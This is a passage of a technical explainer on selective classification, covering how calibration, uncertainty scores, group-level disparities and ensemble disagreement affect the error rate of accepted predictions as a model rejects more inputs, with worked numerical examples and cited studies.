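*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) defines perfect calibration as an exact match between confidence and accuracy at every confidence level $t$. The error rate at level $t$ is then $1-t$, which falls as confidence rises, so raising the threshold can never increase selective risk. Calibration also limits that risk, so if the system accepts only predictions with at least 90% confidence, at most 10% of them will be wrong.

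A user of a calibrated model can calculate the selective risk without labels by averaging one minus the confidence over the accepted cases. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, Chow pointed to the same possibility for the optimal system, whose error rate follows directly from the rejection rate at each threshold. Both calculations assume that the probabilities are the true ones.

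Selective risk falls steadily as less confident cases are rejected if the model is more accurate on cases where it is more confident, even if its confidences are poorly calibrated. Suppose a model gives confidences of 99%, 98% and 97% to three groups of cases and is right on 90%, 75% and 60% of them. Its confidence is 37 points too high on the last group, but rejecting that group and then the middle one lowers selective risk each time.

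Rabanser and Papernot argue that recalibrating with any non-decreasing correction leaves the risk-coverage curve unchanged. The correction has to be strictly increasing, though, because one that is flat over some range gives the same score to inputs that had different scores. They advise against histogram binning, which replaces a range of scores with a single value, because the choice of which tied cases to reject is then effectively random.

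Temperature scaling, the most common correction, can also change the order. It divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. If one input has raw outputs of 1, 0 and −10 and another has 1.8, 0 and 0, their highest class probabilities are 73% and 75%. Dividing the outputs by 2 lowers these to 62% and 55%, so the second input becomes the less certain one. In practice the effect seems small. On CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, Rabanser and Papernot found that temperature scaling clearly improved the calibration of three networks but left their selective performance largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks improved selective performance the most, because averaging reordered the predictions.

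### Why a low calibration error can hide a rise

Researchers usually summarise calibration with one number, the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of predictions in its bin. A small bin can therefore be badly calibrated without affecting the result much.

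Suppose a model has 99% confidence on 5% of its cases but is right on only 80% of them. On the other 95% it has 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time. Its expected calibration error is $0.05\times 19$, or just under 1 percentage point, which most people would call good. At full coverage its selective risk is 10.5%. If the hospital tightens the threshold to accept only the cases with 99% confidence, the risk nearly doubles to 20%.

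A low calibration error does limit how much the risk can rise near full coverage. Let the expected calibration error be $\varepsilon$, put both thresholds at the edges of bins, and suppose the system keeps at least as many cases as it rejects in the step. Then

$$R(\tau')-R(\tau)\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\phi(\tau)}$$

The model assigns higher confidence to the kept cases than to the rejected slice, so any rise in selective risk must come from miscalibration, which totals at most $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 1%, a step from full coverage can raise selective risk by at most 1 percentage point, while a step from 10% coverage could raise it by 10. This limit does not apply within a bin, because the expected calibration error depends only on bin averages. It can be zero even if the score ranks the cases inside every bin backwards.

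Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, provide evidence that calibration can improve while ranking gets worse. They compared ordinary training with four calibration techniques, using one network design on a set of small photographs. All four techniques lowered the expected calibration error but increased the area under the risk-coverage curve, which means a higher selective risk on average over all coverages. Margin-based label smoothing, for example, halved the calibration error from 3.76% to 1.87% but increased the area from 0.129 to 0.135. Accuracy at full coverage was almost the same with and without it (64.7% and 64.8%), so a weaker classifier cannot explain much of the increase in area. However, these areas do not show whether rejecting more predictions raised the error rate at any point along a curve.

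Ao and colleagues also write that a perfectly calibrated model should reach zero risk once it has rejected as many cases as it gets wrong. That requires a perfect ranking, in which every wrong prediction is more uncertain than every right one. The earlier model that labels every scan benign is also perfectly calibrated, but its selective risk stays at 30% no matter how many scans one rejects at random.

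### Optimal rejection and proper scores

A curve that never rises can still be higher than necessary. In the table, classifier 1 has a selective risk of 6.0% at 50% coverage. If its score had ranked group 3 ahead of group 2, the risk at that coverage would have been 5.0%.

Franc and colleagues derived the best possible ranking, which orders inputs by conditional risk. If a system rejects some inputs with a 5% chance of error and accepts equally many with a 10% chance, exchanging the two groups lowers selective risk and leaves coverage unchanged. No further exchange can help once every accepted input has a conditional risk at or below that of every rejected one. The result holds for any fixed classifier, including a poor one, because the exchange changes only which of its outputs the system accepts.

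The ranking is the same whether the user sets a rejection cost, a risk limit or a minimum coverage, but the cut-off differs. A limit on selective risk can put the cut-off far above the limit itself. Suppose half of all inputs have a 1% chance of error, a quarter have 9% and a quarter have 30%, and the limit is 5%. Accepting the first two groups gives a selective risk of 3.7%, so the system can also accept 16% of the riskiest group, chosen at random, before it reaches the limit. The cut-off is therefore 30%, six times the limit. This maximises coverage, but a patient whose scan is accepted from the riskiest group has a 30% chance of a wrong label, even though the system meets its 5% limit. Someone who wants to protect individual patients would have to limit conditional risk instead.

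A proper uncertainty score ranks inputs by conditional risk, so the error rate never decreases as the score increases. Rejecting the inputs with the highest scores first therefore never raises the selective risk, which at every coverage is the lowest that classifier can achieve. A calibrated model's score need not be proper, because the model can give easy and hard inputs the same confidence as long as it matches their average accuracy.

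Franc and colleagues also proposed two ways to learn a proper score for an existing classifier. One trains a second model to predict the classifier's loss on each input. The other minimises a new loss function that closely approximates the area under the risk-coverage curve. They proved that both recover a proper score as the amount of data grows without limit, but with limited data the learned score can still contain ranking errors. Rabanser and Papernot suggest a related check for any classifier, which is to test whether a second model can predict the classifier's mistakes better than the classifier's own confidence does. If it can, the ranking can be improved.

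### When the score tracks a different loss

Some uncertainty scores estimate only part of the conditional risk. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, split the risk $T(x)$ in two:

$$T(x)=A(x)+E(x)$$

$A(x)$ is the risk that even the best possible predictor would have on this input, because the input does not fully determine the label. $E(x)$ is the regret, the extra risk from using this model instead of the best one. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025) showed that a system built to minimise expected regret should reject on regret alone. Minimising selective risk instead requires a threshold on the total, $A(x) + E(x)$.

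The slice rule applies to both averages, but the averages can move in opposite directions. Suppose half of a hospital's scans are blurred and half show a rare tumour type. On blurred scans, the best possible reader would be wrong 40% of the time and the classifier is wrong 41% of the time. On scans of the rare tumour, the figures are 2% and 12%.

| Scans accepted | Selective risk | Average regret |
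|---|---|---|
| All | 26.5% | 5.5% |
| Blurred only (threshold on regret) | 41% | 1% |
| Rare type only (threshold on total risk) | 12% | 10% |

A threshold on regret rejects the rare type first, because more training could have prevented most of its errors. Selective risk rises to 41% even though the score measures regret perfectly. Paplhám and colleagues proved that a user who wants to limit both averages should threshold a weighted sum, $(1-\lambda)A(x)+\lambda E(x)$, with $\lambda$ between 1/2 and 1. The sum ranks inputs by total risk when $\lambda$ is 1/2 and by regret when $\lambda$ is 1. They also note that mutual information and the variance of predictions, two common measures of ensemble disagreement, estimate regret.

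### Regression with squared error

The slice rule also holds for a model that predicts a number, such as a patient's annual medical costs, because its derivation doesn't require predictions to be simply right or wrong. If mean squared error replaces the error rate, selective risk falls exactly when the rejected slice has a larger mean squared error than the cases the system keeps.

Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020) derived the optimal rule for this case in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*. The best prediction $f^*(x)$ is the average of $Y$ given the input $x$, and its expected squared error is the conditional variance $\sigma^2(x)$. If each rejection carries a penalty of $\lambda$, the optimal rule accepts a prediction when $\sigma^2(x)\le\lambda$. They proved that the mean squared error of the accepted predictions never rises as $\lambda$ falls. Shah and colleagues' proof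 of a closely related theorem shows why. When the variance threshold is lowered to $\tau'$, the cases still accepted have an average squared error of at most $\tau'$, while each newly rejected case has an expected squared error above $\tau'$.

For a label that is 0 or 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a 1. The variance is largest at $p=0.5$ and falls symmetrically as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. It therefore ranks inputs by uncertainty exactly as the highest class probability does, and the rule agrees with Chow's.

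A trained model $f$ differs from $f^*$, which adds a second term to its expected squared error:

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f(X))^2\mid X=x]=\sigma^2(x)+(f^*(x)-f(x))^2$$

A score that estimates only the variance ignores the squared gap between the model's prediction and the true average. Suppose the kept cases have a variance of 1 and the model misses their average by 3 on each, while the slice has a variance of 4 and the model predicts its average correctly. The expected squared errors are then 1 + 9 = 10 for the kept cases and 4 for the slice, so rejecting the slice raises the selective risk. Denis and colleagues' formula for the loss relative to the optimal system includes the squared gap between $f$ and $f^*$ on accepted cases. It also adds a penalty for each case the system puts on the wrong side of the threshold. The penalty equals the distance between that case's variance and the threshold,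 so mistakes near the threshold add little to the loss.

Rejecting predictions by their exact variance can still raise the error for part of the population. Shah and colleagues constructed an example with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. For 90% of people the variance of the outcome is $0.1x_1+0.15x_2$. For the other 10% it is $0.1x_1+0.15(1-x_2)$, so it falls as $x_2$ rises. The system isn't given group membership, so its score is the variance over everyone, $0.1x_1+0.12x_2+0.015$. At full coverage the mean squared error is 0.125 in both groups. As the threshold tightens, the system keeps people with low $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the overall error falls. It drops towards zero in the majority but rises towards 0.15 in the minority. Shah and colleagues proved that the error falls in every group if the model's predicted mean and variance are correct for each group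 separately.

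## How the distribution of confidence decides the direction, overall and within groups

Shah and colleagues built that example to recreate in regression an effect already known from classification. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) had described it in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, where they trained classifiers on five image and text datasets and raised the confidence threshold on each. Overall selective accuracy (one minus selective risk) rose on every dataset, but it fell in some groups of cases. They explained both results with a single distribution that combines the model's confidence with whether its prediction is right.

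### The margin

Suppose a model with two classes gives its chosen label the probability $p$. Jones and colleagues measure its confidence as

$$c=\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is 0 when the model gives both classes 50%, about 1 when $p$ is 88%, and 2.3 when $p$ is 99%. It ranks cases in the same order as $p$, so the risk-coverage curve stays the same. The margin is $c$ if the label is right and $-c$ if it is wrong. Confident mistakes therefore lie far to the left of zero, confident correct answers lie far to the right, and uncertain predictions lie close to zero, whether right or wrong.

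A system that requires a confidence of at least $t$ accepts the cases with margins above $t$, which are right, and those below $-t$, which are wrong. Since $t$ is a minimum confidence, tightening means raising it. Let $F(m)$ be the share of cases with a margin of at most $m$. Selective accuracy is then

$$A(t)=\frac{1-F(t)}{F(-t)+1-F(t)}$$

The table applies this formula to two invented groups and to a population that mixes them. Each group's margins follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

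| Cases | Accuracy at full coverage | Coverage at $t=1$ | Selective accuracy at $t=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with mean margin 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| Group with mean margin −0.5 | 31% | 38% | 18% |
| Population with 90% from the first group, 10% from the second | 79% | 51% | 90% |

The threshold cuts selective risk from 21% to 10% overall but raises it from 69% to 82% in the small group. That group accounts for about a third of errors at full coverage and 60% of accepted errors at $t=1$. A hospital that tracked only the overall rate would conclude that the threshold works well.

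### Why 50% accuracy is the dividing line

Raising $t$ slightly rejects the right answers just above $t$ and the wrong ones just below $-t$. Selective accuracy improves if this removes a larger proportion of the accepted errors than of the accepted right answers. With $f$ for the density of the margin, Jones and colleagues write the condition as

$$\frac{f(-t)}{F(-t)}\ \ge\ \frac{f(t)}{1-F(t)}$$

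This is the slice rule expressed in margins. For the group with mean 1, the left side at $t=1$ is 2.4 and the right side is 0.8, so raising the threshold slightly removes three times as large a share of the errors as of the right answers. For the group with mean −0.5, the two sides are 1.1 and 1.9, so it removes a larger share of the right answers than of the errors.

Whether the condition holds at every $t$ depends on how the left tail of the distribution thins out. Jones and colleagues call a distribution left-log-concave if the logarithm of $F$ is concave to the left of the mean. This means that as you move left from the mean in equal steps, each step cuts off at least as large a proportion of the remaining tail as the one before. Normal and uniform distributions have this property, as does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread, even if it has two peaks.

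Their Proposition 1 concerns margin distributions that are symmetric about the mean and left-log-concave. For these distributions, tightening the threshold never lowers selective accuracy if accuracy at full coverage is at least 50%, and never raises it otherwise.

The proof uses the distribution's symmetry about its mean $\mu$. The tail above $t$ mirrors the tail below $2\mu-t$, so the condition compares the ratio $f/F$ at $-t$ and $2\mu-t$. When accuracy is above 50%, $\mu$ is positive and $-t$ is the point further left. For $t$ above $\mu$, both points are in the left half of the distribution, where left-log-concavity makes the ratio larger at $-t$, so errors disappear faster than correct predictions as the threshold rises. The same result holds for smaller $t$ after a short extra step. When accuracy is below 50%, $\mu$ is negative, so the two points swap order and the inequality reverses.

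Jones and colleagues also proved a converse. If selective accuracy never falls as the threshold rises for any shifted copy of a symmetric distribution with at least 50% accuracy, the distribution must be left-log-concave. Selective accuracy can therefore fall when a symmetric distribution has heavy tails. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the normal but has a much larger share of extreme values. With its centre at 2 and a scale of 1, accuracy is 85% at full coverage and 88% at $t=1$, but only 69% at $t=5$, where coverage is 15%. At very high thresholds, the two tails are almost equally thick, so the remaining predictions are right only slightly more than half the time.

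Real margin distributions are often skewed, and Proposition 2 covers those that can be made by skewing a symmetric distribution. If selective accuracy never falls for the symmetric distribution, it also never falls for a version skewed to the right, because the skew makes confident errors rarer and confident correct answers more common. Likewise, if selective accuracy never rises for the symmetric distribution, it never rises for a version skewed to the left.

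Neither proposition covers a model with more than 50% accuracy and a left skew, and Jones and colleagues left open which distributions make the curve change direction. A cluster of confident mistakes can cause this change. Suppose 80% of a group's margins follow a normal distribution with mean 1 and the other 20% follow one with mean −3, both with a standard deviation of 1. Selective accuracy starts at 67%, reaches 69% at $t=0.3$, then falls to 65% at $t=1$ and 43% at $t=2$. The first rejections remove low-confidence predictions, which include many errors. Later rejections remove moderately confident correct predictions, while most of the cluster stays above the threshold.

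### The first rejections of a two-class model

Another consequence, which Jones and colleagues do not state, follows from their condition at $t=0$. Suppose a two-class model's margin has a density that is continuous and positive at zero. In a thin slice of the least confident cases, about half the margins lie on each side of zero, so the model is wrong about half the time. Rejecting that slice lowers selective risk whenever the full-coverage error rate $R(0)$ is below one half:

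$$\left.\frac{dR}{dt}\right|_{t=0}=-f(0)\,[1-2R(0)]$$

For the group with mean margin 1, raising $t$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers selective risk by about 1.6 percentage points. In such a model, selective risk can rise only at higher thresholds. If the error rate is above one half, the first rejections raise selective risk. The same holds within any group that meets the assumptions.

Continuity at zero is a milder assumption than it looks, because it does not require calibration. Suppose a model gives some tumours about a 50% chance of being malignant, but 70% of them are. The model is right 70% of the time when it labels tumours just above 50% malignant, and 30% of the time when it labels those just below 50% benign. If both groups are equally common, the average error rate is 50%.

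The two sides no longer cancel if the label changes at a probability other than 50%, as when a hospital flags every scan with more than a 20% chance of malignancy. With three classes, the lowest possible confidence requires a three-way tie, which is rare. Jones and colleagues observed a dip in the density near zero on their only three-class dataset. The first cases rejected then have higher confidence, and their error rate need not be one half. The same problem arises with scores such as ensemble disagreement, because the cases ranked least certain need not have predictions close to 50%. If a two-class model assigns high confidence to nearly every case, the density at zero may be positive but tiny, and the result then applies to very few cases.

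### Five datasets

Jones and colleagues chose datasets in which a misleading cue usually accompanies the correct label. In one, the task is to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. Such a model fails on patients with fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

Each combination of label and cue formed a group. The study followed the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage, called the worst group. The model never received an example's group as an input.

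| Dataset | Task | Misleading cue | Typical worst group | Its selective accuracy as the threshold tightens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | blond hair or not, in photographs | gender | blond men | falls |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird, in photographs | background | waterbirds on land | rises, then falls |
| CheXpert-device | pleural effusion, on X-rays | tube or other support device | effusion without a device | rises, then falls |
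| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of Christianity | toxic comments that mention it | mixed |
| MultiNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | negation words | neutral pairs with negation | rises slowly |

Overall selective accuracy improved on all five datasets. The worst groups are small. Blond men, for example, appear in 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training images, so they hardly affect the average.

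The CelebA result fits Proposition 1, since the model was right on fewer than half of the blond men at full coverage. In this group, more confident predictions were more likely to be wrong. On Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, the worst group's accuracy was above 50%, but its margins were left-skewed (skewness of −0.30 and −0.33), a case neither proposition covers. If the model is wrong on half of the unsure cases and many of the remaining errors are confident ones, one would expect accuracy to improve at first and decline later.

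Even when the worst group improved, the gains were small. Stanford AI Lab's plain-language account of the work reports that on Waterbirds, CheXpert-device and CivilComments, the worst group's accuracy rose by at most 10 points before coverage fell so low that the estimates became noisy. On MultiNLI, reducing coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 points. Jones and colleagues repeated the experiments with a score based on dropout and found similar patterns, with a larger drop on Waterbirds.

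To judge whether a threshold treats the worst group fairly, they compared it with an imaginary selector that, at each threshold, accepts as many right and as many wrong predictions as the real one but picks them at random, regardless of group. The overall curve stays the same, but a group with many errors benefits because the selector removes the same share of errors from every group. In the invented population above, it would raise the small group's selective accuracy from 31% to 52%, whereas the real threshold lowers it to 18%. On all five datasets, the worst group did worse under the real thresholds than under the imaginary selector.

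Matching the reference is difficult even when every group has more than 50% accuracy. Close to full coverage, Jones and colleagues showed, it requires

$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)}\le\frac{\text{error rate of the others}}{\text{error rate of the worst group}}$$

If the worst group is wrong three times as often as the others, it must also have at least three times as many borderline cases for its size. They also proved that if two groups have log-concave margin distributions of the same shape, but one is shifted, the worse group doesn't beat the reference at any threshold. The margins on CheXpert-device come close to this pattern.

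### The 50% line in newer models

Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, test the dividing line on models that Jones and colleagues did not study. They used three vision-language models without further training. These models classify a photograph by comparing it with short text descriptions. On Waterbirds, the researchers gave each model either the names of 200 bird species, which they then pooled into two classes, or only the words "waterbird" and "landbird". Accuracy was much higher with the species names. The confidence score was the gap between the two class scores. With two classes, this gap ranks cases in the same order as the highest class probability.

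The table gives selective risk at target coverages of 90%, 80% and 70%.

| Model | Names offered | Worst group | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | species | 30.6%, 28.1%, 24.0% | 12.6%, 9.8%, 6.9% |
| LAION CLIP | species | 30.0%, 25.7%, 21.4% | 10.0%, 7.3%, 5.0% |
| SigLIP | species | 6.7%, 5.3%, 3.5% | 2.8%, 1.5%, 0.7% |
| OpenAI CLIP | two words | 57.2%, 58.9%, 60.8% | 27.9%, 26.0%, 24.6% |
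| LAION CLIP | two words | 73.0%, 76.7%, 78.6% | 37.2%, 36.2%, 34.7% |
| SigLIP | two words | 51.2%, 52.3%, 52.7% | 14.6%, 12.2%, 10.3% |

As coverage shrinks, the worst group's error rate falls in every row where it is below 50% and rises in every row where it is above 50%. The overall rate falls even in the rows where the worst group's rate rises. SigLIP's rise is only 1.5 points and may be due to chance, but the rises for the other two models are larger.

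This pattern depends on the score. Sahoo and colleagues also tried using only the winning class's raw output. With the two-word descriptions, the worst group's selective risk fell slightly for all three models as coverage shrank, from 68.9% to 67.2% for LAION CLIP. A raw output is not zero when the classes tie, so a margin built from it need not have the shape that Proposition 1 requires. But this score gave a higher overall selective risk than the gap did at 70% coverage. On NICO++, a second collection of photographs, it also raised the worst group's selective risk by 5 to 7 points at 80% coverage.

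Sahoo and colleagues pasted the same birds onto different scenes and traced part of the problem to the backgrounds. With the species names, switching the background between land and water changed the gap score 1.4 to 1.7 times as much as switching to another scene of the same type. A forest background can thus cause a waterbird to get a confident wrong label.

### Training for equal accuracy

Low accuracy at full coverage causes much of the trouble, so Jones and colleagues tried to remove it first. They used group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which trains a model to minimise the average loss of the group where that loss is highest. The resulting models had similar accuracy and similar margin distributions across groups. As the threshold tightened, the worst group's selective accuracy improved on all five datasets, at about the same pace as the imaginary selector's, though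 small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device.

Two other MultiNLI groups still lost accuracy at around 20% overall coverage, when the system answered fewer than 1% of their cases. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident examples from those groups and found that 17 were mislabeled in the dataset. At such low coverage, label errors can be mistaken for model errors.

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and someone has to decide in advance which groups matter. It also doesn't always equalise accuracy across groups. Surana (2026) applied it in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* to 200,000 comments from the same source as CivilComments, grouped by the identity each comment mentions. Overall risk rose as the system rejected more comments, the opposite of what Jones and colleagues had found.

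Surana attributes this to poor calibration, with an expected calibration error of 13%. That alone cannot explain it, since a poorly calibrated model can still rank its predictions well by confidence. Group DRO had also failed to make the model equally accurate across groups, which Jones and colleagues relied on. The error rate was 20.5 points higher for comments mentioning white people than for comments mentioning no identity, compared with 19.9 points higher after ordinary training. Comments mentioning no identity still received 83% of the group weight. The result shows that group DRO can fail, but it is little evidence about models that are equally accurate across groups.

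With ordinary training, overall selective risk in Surana's study fell from 5.35% to 0.75% at 70% coverage. The error rate on comments mentioning white people was still 11 percentage points higher than on comments mentioning no identity. Many of the errors on comments mentioning white people were made with high confidence, such as labelling an attack on Nazis as toxic, and a confidence threshold does not reject those. The test set had only 276 comments in this group, so the exact figures are uncertain.

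### Calibration within each group

Lee et al. (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, proved that if a two-class model's probabilities are calibrated separately within each group, every group's selective accuracy rises or stays level as the threshold tightens, even if the groups differ in accuracy. This is because the general argument for calibrated models then applies within each group. To approach this condition, they train a separate predictor for each group on shared features, and penalise features for which the predictor for a case's own group does better than one from a randomly chosen group.

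The guarantee covers groups defined by an attribute, such as men, but not the groups that Jones and colleagues studied, which combine an attribute with the true label, such as blond men. Everyone in that group is blond, so a model calibrated within it would have to give each of them a 100% probability of being blond. A model can therefore be calibrated for men and for women and still become less accurate on blond men as it rejects more predictions.

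For regression, Shah and colleagues give a corresponding condition on each group's mean and variance. On a dataset of medical costs, tightening a threshold on estimated variance reduced the squared error for women, who were the majority, and increased it for men. In their constructed example, leaving the second input out of the score makes the error fall towards 0.075 in both groups, although the majority's error would otherwise have fallen towards zero.

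### Which groups the system answers

A group's selective risk can also look good because the system rejects most of its difficult cases. The vision-language models of Sahoo and colleagues, with species names and a target of 80% coverage, answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often for their least-covered Waterbirds group than overall. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify disparities when uncertainty is concentrated in under-represented groups. Rabanser and Papernot add that an institution could abuse this by deliberately abstaining on people it does not want to serve.

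*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) proposes a different rule for small subgroups, which makes predictions consistent with the broader groups they belong to and abstains only where the evidence rules out every definite prediction. With a plain confidence threshold, evaluators have to measure both coverage and selective risk for each group, because a 5% selective risk may mean that the system serves a group well or that it answers only the easiest tenth of that group's cases.

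## Why rejecting on ensemble disagreement can first raise the error

If a two-class model is right more than half the time and rejects on confidence, its first rejections normally lower selective risk, because about half of its least confident predictions are wrong. This reasoning does not apply to an ensemble that rejects on disagreement, because the cases on which its members differ most need not be those where the averaged probability is close to 50%. The averaged prediction may well be right on those cases, so rejecting them can raise selective risk.

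### The two parts of total uncertainty

The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}H(p_m)}_{\text{average member uncertainty}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\sum_k p_m(k)\log\frac{p_m(k)}{\bar p(k)}$. It measures how far one member's probabilities are from the average and is zero only when the two are identical. The average of these divergences over the members is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. Gillis and Trappenberg trace its use as an uncertainty score to Houlsby and colleagues in 2011, and the additive split to Depeweg and colleagues in 2018.

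Suppose three ensemble members predict probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 that a tumour is malignant. The average prediction is 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.673. The entropies of the individual predictions are 0.325, 0.673 and 0.611, which average 0.536. The difference, 0.137, measures the members' disagreement.

Entropy is one way to make the split. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) derives a family of splits, one for each way of scoring a prediction. The table applies three of them to the same scan. The Brier loss is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, and the zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

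| Loss behind the split | Total | Average member uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (entropy) | 0.673 | 0.536 | 0.137 |
| Brier loss | 0.480 | 0.360 | 0.120 |
| Zero-one loss | 0.400 | 0.267 | 0.133 |

With the Brier loss, disagreement is the variance of the members' probabilities, summed over the classes. With the zero-one loss, total uncertainty is one minus the highest average probability, which is the most common confidence score. The disagreement part of this total is zero whenever all members favour the same class, however much their probabilities differ.

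Many papers call the member part "aleatoric", meaning noise that more data would not remove, and the disagreement part "epistemic", meaning what the model has yet to learn. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) warns that these labels are exact only if every member is perfectly calibrated. Otherwise the member part can include some of the epistemic uncertainty, which makes the disagreement part too small.

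Total uncertainty and disagreement can put two scans in opposite orders:

| Scan | Members' probabilities of malignancy | Total uncertainty (entropy) | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.693 | 0 |
| B | 0.99, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.456 | 0.105 |

If the 51% is accurate, the ensemble mislabels 49% of scans like A. On scan B, all three members favour malignancy and differ only in how strongly, and we assume they are right. A threshold on total uncertainty rejects A first, whereas a threshold on disagreement rejects B first and A last.

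Scan A is an extreme case of a general limit. With $K$ classes, total uncertainty cannot exceed $\log K$, so

$$\text{disagreement}\le\log K-\text{average member uncertainty}$$

When every ensemble member assigns nearly equal probabilities to the classes, the members' predictions can differ only slightly. The most ambiguous inputs therefore cannot rank highest by disagreement if the members' predictions differ sharply on other inputs.

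### A thousand cases in three slices

Suppose an ensemble labels 1,000 cases and gets 90 wrong. The 200 cases with high disagreement contain 10 errors, the 300 with moderate disagreement contain 60, and the 500 with low disagreement contain 20.

| Slices rejected | Cases accepted | Accepted errors | Selective risk | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 90 | 9% | 9% |
| High disagreement | 800 | 80 | 10% | 8% |
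| High and moderate disagreement | 500 | 20 | 4% | 2% |

The first step raises selective risk because only 5% of the high-disagreement cases are wrong, compared with 9% of all cases. The second step lowers it because 20% of the moderate cases are wrong. A hospital whose doctors can review a fifth of the scans would get less reliable automatic labels than if it rejected nothing. If errors are spread evenly among the moderate cases, the hospital would have to reject about 27% of all cases to bring selective risk back to 9%.

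Summary measures don't show the problem. The area under the ROC curve is 60%, so the score is better than chance. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) uses a ratio that is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one and negative for "perverse" uncertainty estimates, which are higher for right predictions than for wrong ones. Here the ratio is positive, about 0.2, because it combines all thresholds and the good second step outweighs the bad first one.

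The error would not rise if the same slices were rejected in a different order. Rejecting the moderate slice first would lower selective risk from 9% to 4.3%, and then rejecting the high-disagreement slice would lower it to 4.0%.

Disagreement produces a profile like this one only if errors are rare where the members differ most and more common where they differ less. Label noise, shared mistakes and averaging can each contribute to this pattern. A small ensemble adds another difficulty.

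### Ambiguous inputs on which the members agree

On the blurred scans in the earlier example of regret, even the best possible reader would be wrong 40% of the time. Suppose this is because 60% of the scans are benign and nothing in the image distinguishes them from the rest. The ensemble members all learn from the same scans, so each predicts a probability of about 60% that a scan is benign, and their disagreement is close to zero. More training data makes the members agree more closely but does not change the error rate.

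By design, disagreement does not measure this kind of error. In active learning, a developer chooses which unlabelled examples to pay an expert to label. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that choosing by total entropy wastes labelling on noisy inputs, when the aim is to find inputs the model can still learn from. Disagreement suits that aim better, but when a hospital uses it to reject scans, it has the same drawback as a threshold on regret.

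Disagreement can also be low when a model has little information. *Linear Opinion Pooling for Uncertainty Quantification on Graphs* (2024) describes a model that classifies items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. On three datasets, its accuracy fell at high rejection rates when mutual information was the score. The paper suggests that some predictions made with almost no information had low mutual information, so they were among the last to be rejected. Here the error rose late in the rejection order rather than at the start, but for the same reason, which is that cases with a high chance of error ranked lowest in disagreement.

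How much this matters depends on the task. Ambiguity causes few errors when the labels are nearly noise-free, but it may cause a large share of them when experts often disagree about the right label, as they do on many medical images.

### Mistakes that the members share

Members can also agree on a wrong answer when nothing in the image justifies the mistake. Inoue (2019), in *Adaptive Ensemble Prediction for Deep Neural Networks based on Confidence Level*, trained two GoogLeNet networks that differed only in their random numbers. He ran both on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, which he ranked by the first network's confidence and split into ten groups of 5,000.

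Among the 5,000 photographs in the most confident tenth, the first network misclassified 43, and the second made the same mistake on all 43. The two networks disagreed on only 2 photographs, and the first was right on both. In the next tenth, the first network made 139 mistakes, and the second gave a different answer on 3 of them. A disagreement score based on the two networks' labels would have flagged 3 of the 182 mistakes in these two tenths.

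Inoue attributes such mistakes to regions that the network failed to learn, because it is too simple or had too few training examples there. His example is a small area of class A inside a region of class B. A network that has not learned this area labels everything in it B, with high confidence. A second network trained with different random numbers does the same, because the cause is the design and the data. But near a boundary that the networks have learned, random differences between them decide which side an input falls on, and averaging their predictions helps.

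Averaging also brought no significant gain in the most confident fifth when AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, made the first prediction and GoogLeNet the second.

The 43 mistakes make up less than 1% of the photographs in their tenth of the ranking, and so few confident shared mistakes could not make the low-disagreement group worse than average. The middle of the ranking is more relevant, because GoogLeNet's error rate was 29.6% between the 50th and 60th percentile, and averaging two networks did not lower it. If most of those errors were shared, as in the more confident tenths, many error-prone photographs would have low disagreement scores and be ranked as safe.

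The problem can also arise in networks that replace slow engineering simulations and predict a whole field of values, such as the pressure on a surface. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) cautions that highly correlated ensemble members give a narrow spread even when their shared prediction is inaccurate.

### Errors that averaging removes

An ensemble averages its members' predictions to get a better prediction, and measures how much they differ to get an uncertainty score. The averaging removes errors from precisely the cases that the score ranks as uncertain.

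Suppose a three-member ensemble labels 200 scans, and its average always follows the majority. The members disagree on 100 scans. Exactly one member is wrong on 90 of these, and two are wrong on the other 10. The members agree on the remaining 100 scans, and all three are wrong on 20 of them.

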